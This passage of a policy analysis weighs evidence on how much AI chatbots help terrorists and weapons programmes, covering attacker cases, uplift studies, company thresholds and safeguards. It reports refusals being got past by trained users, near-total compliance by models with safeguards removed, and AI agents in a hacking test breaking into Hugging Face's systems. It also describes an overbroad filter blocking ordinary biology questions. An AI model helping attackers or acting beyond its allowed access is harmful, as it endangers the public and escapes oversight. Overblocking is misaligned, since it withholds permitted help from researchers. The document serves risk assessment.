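But former fighters may exaggerate to interest a visitor, and outsiders can't easily check what happened to the 200 men. The fighters can't easily tell what AI contributed either. eNCA mentions the internet, foreign expertise and homegrown expertise as well as AI. The foreigners who taught commanders to use chatbots may have taught them other things on the same visits, so any later improvement in the bombs could have come from the chatbots, the visitors or both.

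Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because the chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2025. Interviewees said the chatbots sometimes refused their requests but that trained users got past the refusals. Juelich did not test whether those users would get past today's safeguards.

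The interviews are therefore good evidence that an active terrorist group has organised its use of AI, but they don't reliably show how much AI has improved its fighting.

### Individual attackers

On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms while preparing. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. This is plausible, although OpenAI has an interest in saying so. Given his military background, the soldier probably needed less help than most people and could have managed with a search engine.

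In May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with sending him materials, a kind of help a chatbot can't give. People built bombs of this general type long before chatbots existed, so his use of the program doesn't show that he needed it.

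In other cases the link to AI is weaker. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* says that attackers in Florida and in Pirkkala, Finland, may have used AI to plan. The Pirkkala attack was a stabbing, which seems to require no technical help. In another case, a shooter allegedly planned the attack with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not contact the local police although its safety team had recommended it. If this is right, the company missed a chance to have the attack stopped.

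Research by Broekaert and Webber, cited in Small Wars Journal, found that the number of terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, lists more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths.

That comes to a little over two deaths per case, close to the average of just under two for all terrorist attacks in 2025. So these cases provide no evidence that attackers with chatbots kill far more people than attackers without them. The comparison is rough, because the count includes plots as well as attacks, and the cases that reach the press may not be typical. Although the deaths are linked to AI, nobody has shown that fewer people would have died without it.

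### Whether a search would have served

Tech Against Terrorism also tried to measure what chatbots add to a web search. It gave 27 models requests based on real terrorist uses and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what an ordinary search would easily find. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining answers gave such help.

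*Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, compared AI models' answers with what web searches turn up. The testers had an automated agent run equivalent searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how far each model's answer went beyond that. For questions about explosives and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer would not help an attacker. On these questions, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on.

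The article calls all its figures lower bounds, because the testers asked each question only once and never persisted after a refusal. That is reasonable for how often models comply. GAO's investigators, for example, did persist, and they got a plan from every chatbot they tried. But the figure for useful answers isn't necessarily too low. Nobody tried to use the answers, and the graders may have been generous. But many beginners search less well than a competent person, so an answer might help them more than its grade suggests.

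The one-third figure also depends on which models the testers chose, because it is an average over all 27. Of these, 23 were open-weight and only four were closed. Two of the open-weight models, whose safeguards had been removed, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. An attacker who uses one popular chatbot could get much more or much less help than the average.

*Guardrails Under Test* also responds to the claim that everything was already on the internet. It argues that people who make this claim look for one decisive piece of information that turns someone who can't build a weapon into someone who can. For a person radicalising alone, it predicts that many small effects will add up over a long exchange, as the model corrects a misunderstanding, settles a doubt or treats the project as serious. This may well be true, but a test made of single questions can't detect this cumulative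 effect.

The article also accepts the sceptics' point that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, but uses it to argue against them. An open-weight model without safeguards, running on a private computer, fits that description and leaves no record with any company. Small models fit the description better than large ones. The article says one recent open-weight model is too large to run at home, although someone abroad could offer it as a service.

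### What Anthropic has seen

AI companies can study misuse more directly than outside researchers because they can investigate conversations on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concerned conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of these, people had Claude write software for weapons or targeting. In the other two, they used it to gather intelligence or make purchases.

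Anthropic says the people who developed weapons software already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. They mostly used Claude to do skilled work faster, which is a difference of degree.

The Yemeni case is less clear. A group in the north used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The group test-fired a weapon, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

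Anthropic's report doesn't establish whether the group could have hired engineers. If it could have, AI saved it money and time. If it had no realistic way of finding any, AI supplied something it would otherwise have lacked, and the new-actor test would then depend on whether the group could do everything else. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban couldn't take back all the help it had received.

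Anthropic also describes five biological cases. The users were working scientists, some with links to state or military institutions, whose research could serve medicine as well as weapons. They had bypassed the company's ban on use from their countries. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. In one case, it judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with study design and data analysis.

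Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication. He called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber may know more than Anthropic published, but the published cases don't establish that anyone was developing a weapon.

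Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. But such a search can't cover open-weight models, which attackers with the most to hide have the most reason to use.

### What MI5 has seen

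Security services can watch both suspects and chatbots, though they publish few details. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on 13 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons.

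CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that McCallum said this had not happened yet. He worried that fairly unsophisticated attackers "may have a capability uplift" if governments did not control AI effectively. That is close to the new-actor test, but McCallum presented it as a possibility.

The MI5 head's account had changed little in a year. In October 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and he warned against hype, according to KRDO. In 2026 he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5 that would "separate the bluster from the realities", according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). The decision to create the centre suggests that the evidence MI5 already had was unclear.

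Reports of the speech give no number of cases, and outsiders can't check the claims. The attempts to improve attacks with AI may also have failed. Still, MI5 hears of plots that never reach a court, so its view that AI has not yet produced a terrorist biological weapon deserves more weight than the lack of press reports of one.

### Quiet years and chatbot logs

Sceptics often point out that no AI-enabled catastrophe has happened. For a rare event this is very weak evidence. Take Righetti's central estimates of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic: 0.15 per cent without AI help and 1.0 per cent with it. The chance of four quiet years in a row is then

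0.9985⁴ ≈ 99.4 per cent without the help

0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1 per cent with it

Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely would put the chance that the lower one is right at 51 per cent after four quiet years. They would need more than 250 quiet years to become 90 per cent sure. Even this calculation overstates how informative the four years are, because the models available in most of them were much weaker than today's.

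Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against a large risk than against a small one. If chatbots had created a 50 per cent chance of such a catastrophe each year since 2022, the chance of four years without one would be only about 6 per cent. So the record is good evidence that the chatbots of those years did not make mass killing easy for large numbers of people, but we can't tell from it whether they made a tiny risk several times larger.

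The chatbot logs that police find after an attack, which people worried about AI often cite, are also weak evidence. Suppose attackers used chatbots as often as everybody else and got no help from them. If the share of the population using chatbots rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the share of attackers with a chatbot log would rise equally, and researchers would record a fivefold increase in AI-linked attacks. This probably explains some of the increase in 2025.

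The count of cases can also mislead in the other direction. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and cover only the cases that led to a charge. An attacker who used an open-weight model and then destroyed his computer may never be counted. Many people who followed a chatbot's bad advice and gave up won't be counted either, and AI may have made them less dangerous.

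The evidence lacks a comparison with what the same person would have done without AI, though investigators could approximate one. A log that shows an attacker failing repeatedly with ordinary sources, then succeeding once a model explained the mistake, would be much better evidence than a log that shows only that he asked a model for help. The Boko Haram interviews contain some before-and-after stories like this, but too much else changed in the group at the same time to isolate the effect of AI. Investigators could also give an attacker's questions to people with similar training and only a search engine, and see how far they got.

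### Predicting the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, including Juelich (2026), examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. Predictions made before an attack make it harder for people to fit the facts afterward to what they already believed about AI.

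Such an attack would not by itself show that AI's help differs in kind. If the attackers were trained specialists who could have done the same work more slowly, AI would have made a difference of degree, however many people died. If they had no relevant training or expert helper and had earlier failed with ordinary sources, the attack would be strong evidence under the new-actor test. A harm that no state or group could have caused before would pass the new-outcome test, whoever caused it.

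For the new-defences test, it would matter whether the attacker had used a company's chatbot, where somebody could have noticed him, or an open-weight model, where nobody could. One attack could hardly settle the jump test. To settle it, investigators would have to find that serious attempts, including failed ones, had become much more common or more successful soon after a modest improvement in the models.

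## Help to skilled groups and with new kinds of weapon

Most trials of AI help have tested beginners. Some people who work on biosecurity think beginners are the wrong people to watch, because someone with training gets more out of a model, and sooner. They worry about a biologist stuck on one problem outside his field, or a well-funded team that wants a weapon nobody has made before.

### Why skilled users may matter more

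Trained users know what to ask and can often tell a good answer from a bad one, so the objection that novices can't spot a model's mistakes applies much less to them. They also need less help, perhaps with a single problem. Each improvement in a model should therefore become useful to them before it helps beginners. By the time a trial shows beginners succeeding at hard laboratory work, models may have been helping people with partial training for some time, and a company that waits for such a trial will act late.

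Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which covers the company's tests of the model before its June launch, supports part of this. Chemists who tested the model found that it was more helpful to people who knew more. In biology, its laboratory plans stayed superficial until an expert refined them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Some of the company's science fellows tried to use Mythos 5.1 to plan a mass-harm scenario. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they said they had needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

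These are mostly testers' impressions. OpenAI's 2024 study did compare biologists with students, but it gave the two groups different versions of GPT-4. Experts are also harder to study than beginners, because a researcher with three years' experience is hardly comparable to one with twenty. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results.

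### Few, watched and seldom willing

The usual reply is that there are very few experts. Righetti's figures for willingness allow a rough comparison between experts and science and engineering graduates. If all 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience were able to carry out an attack, then at his rate of 0.3 attempts a year per million able people, they would make about one attempt every 22 years. Graduates are only a tenth as willing in his model, but there are 20 million of them. They would make as many attempts as the experts if AI made 1.5 million of them, or 7.5 per cent, able to carry out an attack. An expert's attempt would probably be more likely to succeed, so the share at which graduates pose the same risk as experts should be higher.

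Experts also have employers and colleagues who might notice something odd, though this protection has gaps. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic voluntarily blocked the scientists in its five biological cases and that no legal guardrails exist.

The point about willingness fails for states. A government scientist may work on a weapon because it is his job, without hating humanity. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) cites the American intelligence agencies' assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Fear of retaliation doesn't stop such states from making these weapons, though it may deter their use.

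The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. The number of graduates could outweigh the experts' head start when individuals act alone, but AI's help to skilled people matters more for states and organised groups. Testing experts is useful even to someone who thinks beginners are the greater danger, because gains among experts would give an earlier warning.

### Where the companies draw their lines

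Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise that now limits the development of new ones. In practice, a well-resourced team with the model could develop such a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

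OpenAI draws a similar line in its 2025 framework. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has separate evaluations for the two levels.

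| Threshold | Who gains the ability | To do what | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make and use a known weapon | New-actor |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a top specialist | Develop and use a new weapon | New-actor, sometimes new-outcome |
| OpenAI's High (biology and chemistry) | People with basic relevant training | Create a known threat | New-actor |
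| OpenAI's Critical (biology and chemistry) | An expert, or someone who leaves the work to the model | Create a new threat, or complete the whole process | New-outcome or new-actor |
| OpenAI's Critical (hacking) | Someone who may only state a goal | Break into well-protected systems | New-defences and new-actor |

None of these matches a test exactly. CB-1 requires significant help, which could include speeding up people who would have succeeded anyway, and that would be a difference of degree. CB-2 is closer to a difference in kind, because it depends on whether the model can replace someone the team would otherwise have to recruit. But a new weapon doesn't necessarily cause a new harm, since it may be no deadlier than existing ones. A model at CB-2 would pass the new-outcome test only if the resulting weapon could do something that no state could do before.

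None of the thresholds corresponds to the jump test either. They show whether a model is above or below a line, but they don't measure how steeply the risk rises near it.

The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, the earlier version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the current version requires substitution for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons among the changes to its policy. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without being able to replace such a specialist could plausibly have met the old wording but not the new one.

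### Mythos 5 and its successors

Mythos 5 is roughly such a model. In June 2026 Anthropic treated it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the judgement about CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

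Much of the evidence for this came from an exercise on a harmless problem in plant protection. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in the subject, each had 16 hours to work on it with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three pairs without a subject specialist beat all three pairs with one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long.

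If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No pairs worked without the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been on their own. The figure of 72.5 days is the graders' guess. Because the generalists were microbiologists with doctorates, the exercise shows at most that AI can help scientists work in a neighbouring field. It doesn't show that AI can enable novices to do scientific work.

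Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialists and three generalists. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. Together, the two results suggest that the gap between specialists and generalists who use the model is small on this kind of task.

Other tests of Mythos 5 gave a mixed picture:

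- On a computer-based biological design test that 57 highly skilled people had taken since 2018, the model's average beat at least three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them.
- Seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is very small.
- Five teams of three, each including a biologist with a doctorate, used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Every plan had critical gaps.

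Anthropic based its verdict on CB-2 mainly on two weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an original idea, and its strategic judgement was poor. It would carry out a plan even after noticing a flaw in it, and its first estimates were too optimistic. World-leading specialists are valuable largely because they have good ideas and say when a plan won't work, so it is reasonable to conclude from these weaknesses that the model can't replace one. But a team with some judgement of its own may not need the model to supply it.

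In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert in these tests has yet given any model a 4.

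Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog review of the model's system card, quotes results from another set of 16-hour exercises. In 27 of 32 responses, participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it; the equivalent figure for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 8.4. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed.

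### A verdict that rests on a few experts

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card also agreed with Anthropic's verdict, but objected that it may depend on the opinions of fewer than ten experts. With so few experts, one person's opinion can change the result. If the chemist who gave 0 had not taken part, the chemistry result would have depended on the other two chemists and looked both higher and much more certain.

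Few world-leading specialists exist, so a threshold about replacing them is bound to rely on few people. That partly excuses the small panels, but it doesn't explain the lack of an outside check. The reviewers noted that Anthropic had let outsiders test the model for other dangers but had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk.

They also suspected that the automated biological design test understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of access to computing tools and up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a million tokens cost at most $50, much less than a few hours of a highly paid scientist's time, and a well-funded team could spend far more.

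Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that nobody has said what score would have met the threshold. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company then decides whether the improvement is enough. He doubts that this method would catch a step change in advance. His complaint seems right, though a numerical trigger would be hard to defend when scores depend so much on the task. For example, the graders' estimate of the time saved fell from 72.5 working days in June to 15 in November, though nobody thinks the model had become less capable.

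Outside testers found a weakness in OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its launch. OpenAI rates the model High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions. On one misuse test, an early version with its outer filters switched off refused only about 2 per cent of requests, where earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

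SecureBio also found that the model scored about 61 per cent on its virology test, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other tests. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in biology. This is some evidence against a jump in capability between the two releases, although the jump test is about risk rather than capability.

### Hacking, where the model can do the whole job

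OpenAI's ratings have risen faster for hacking than for biology. The company treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High for biology and chemistry, and its newest models were still High 16 months later. It first rated a model High for hacking in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is loose because the levels for the two fields don't share a common scale, but there is good reason to expect a difference.

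OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in hacking, both of which require the model to do the work itself. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in heavily protected software and combined them into working attacks. It also found and used two unknown flaws during an automated test, and OpenAI began reporting these to the software's maintainers.

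Of the knowledge, execution and intent that an attack requires, a hacker with such a model needs to supply little more than the intent. Sometimes an attack happens without any person intending it. In an earlier incident, which did not involve Astra, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Critical rating requires safeguards even when the company's own staff use the model, and OpenAI now guards against unauthorised actions by the model as well as against malicious users.

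Astra's abilities come close to passing two of the tests. An untrained person who could use the model without safeguards might carry out attacks they could never have learned to do, which would make them a new actor. Because the threshold refers to well-protected systems, reaching it means that some defences that used to work can fail. However, defenders can use the same abilities. A flaw they have found and repaired is useless against anyone who has installed the repair, so a lot depends on who finds it first.

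The new-outcome test is harder to pass. Skilled government hackers could already break into well-protected systems. To kill many people, a hacker who broke in would also have to cause physical damage that nobody could stop or repair in time, and a Critical rating doesn't show that a model can do that.

### How far this carries over to physical harm

A hacking agent can try something, see immediately whether it worked, and try again at almost no cost. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that makes 500 independent attempts overnight has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). With the same odds per attempt, a laboratory team that can make only five attempts a year has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding that year. Good advice raises the team's odds on each attempt, but the team would need better equipment or more staff to make many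 more attempts.

Some biological work is entirely digital, and a skilled team could hand such work to an AI agent much as a hacker can. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version without biological safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent across the tasks and beat the published results in some cases.

A design on a computer is unproven until somebody makes and tests it. Anthropic says it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its tests of Mythos 5 would work. The chemical plans looked plausible on paper but ran into physical constraints that the model could not remove. So the developer doesn't know how good the model's designs are, whereas it can test hacking software by running it.

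This difference could shrink if models came to control laboratory equipment. OpenAI allows for this possibility in its Critical level for biology, which a model can reach by completing the whole process without human intervention. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. The whole workflow was simulated, and a simulation can't reproduce everything that goes wrong with living material.

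At present, AI's effect on hacking is a good guide to what AI may do for the design stage of a weapons programme, but a poor one for the other stages. Help with design favours skilled groups over beginners, because turning a good design into something physical takes a laboratory and staff. A beginner who has only the design is hardly closer to an attack.

### What the line costs biologists

Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for the general public, is the same model with stronger safeguards. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, these safeguards sent almost any question about biology to an older, weaker model instead. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic said that its safeguards across all subjects were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions, but the share must have been far higher for biologists.

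The company defended the broad filter by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's launch by weeks or months for everybody. On 7 August it narrowed the filter, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. People could then ask Fable 5 about their symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still no use for professional biological research or drug development.

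These extra restrictions seem to be aimed at skilled users. By August, questions blocked on Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as having reached CB-1. A beginner whose question is blocked therefore still reaches a model that might help beginners, though it has safeguards of its own. He loses access to the more advanced ability that brought Mythos 5 close to CB-2, which few people without training could have used.

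Anthropic imposed the restrictions even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that the official thresholds don't guide the decisions that matter, and proposes warning levels between them. Anthropic had in effect responded to a large difference of degree without waiting for a difference in kind. The proposal is sensible because published warning levels would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic does this consistently.

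Anthropic's explanation in August also made a stronger claim than its assessment in June, saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If that is literally true, the help differs in kind for at least some people. But the June card says that the model mostly recombined and extended published science, which sounds more like saving a great deal of time. Anthropic may mean that no other source offers so much help at once, which would be a difference of degree.

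Filters can't separate harmful from legitimate research very well, because the two often look the same. Developers of vaccines and medicines, for example, may have to work with the things that make people ill. A filter strict enough to stop a skilled attacker will also stop the scientists who could do the most good with the model, and it may not stop the most capable attackers. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model, though it saw no sign that states were prioritizing this.

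Anthropic's answer is to vet users rather than their questions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it keeps the biology safeguards on the public model and invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for access to the other model. Vetting should work well against a lone attacker with no laboratory or employer, but it is less certain to work against a state programme, which can pose as an ordinary research institute.
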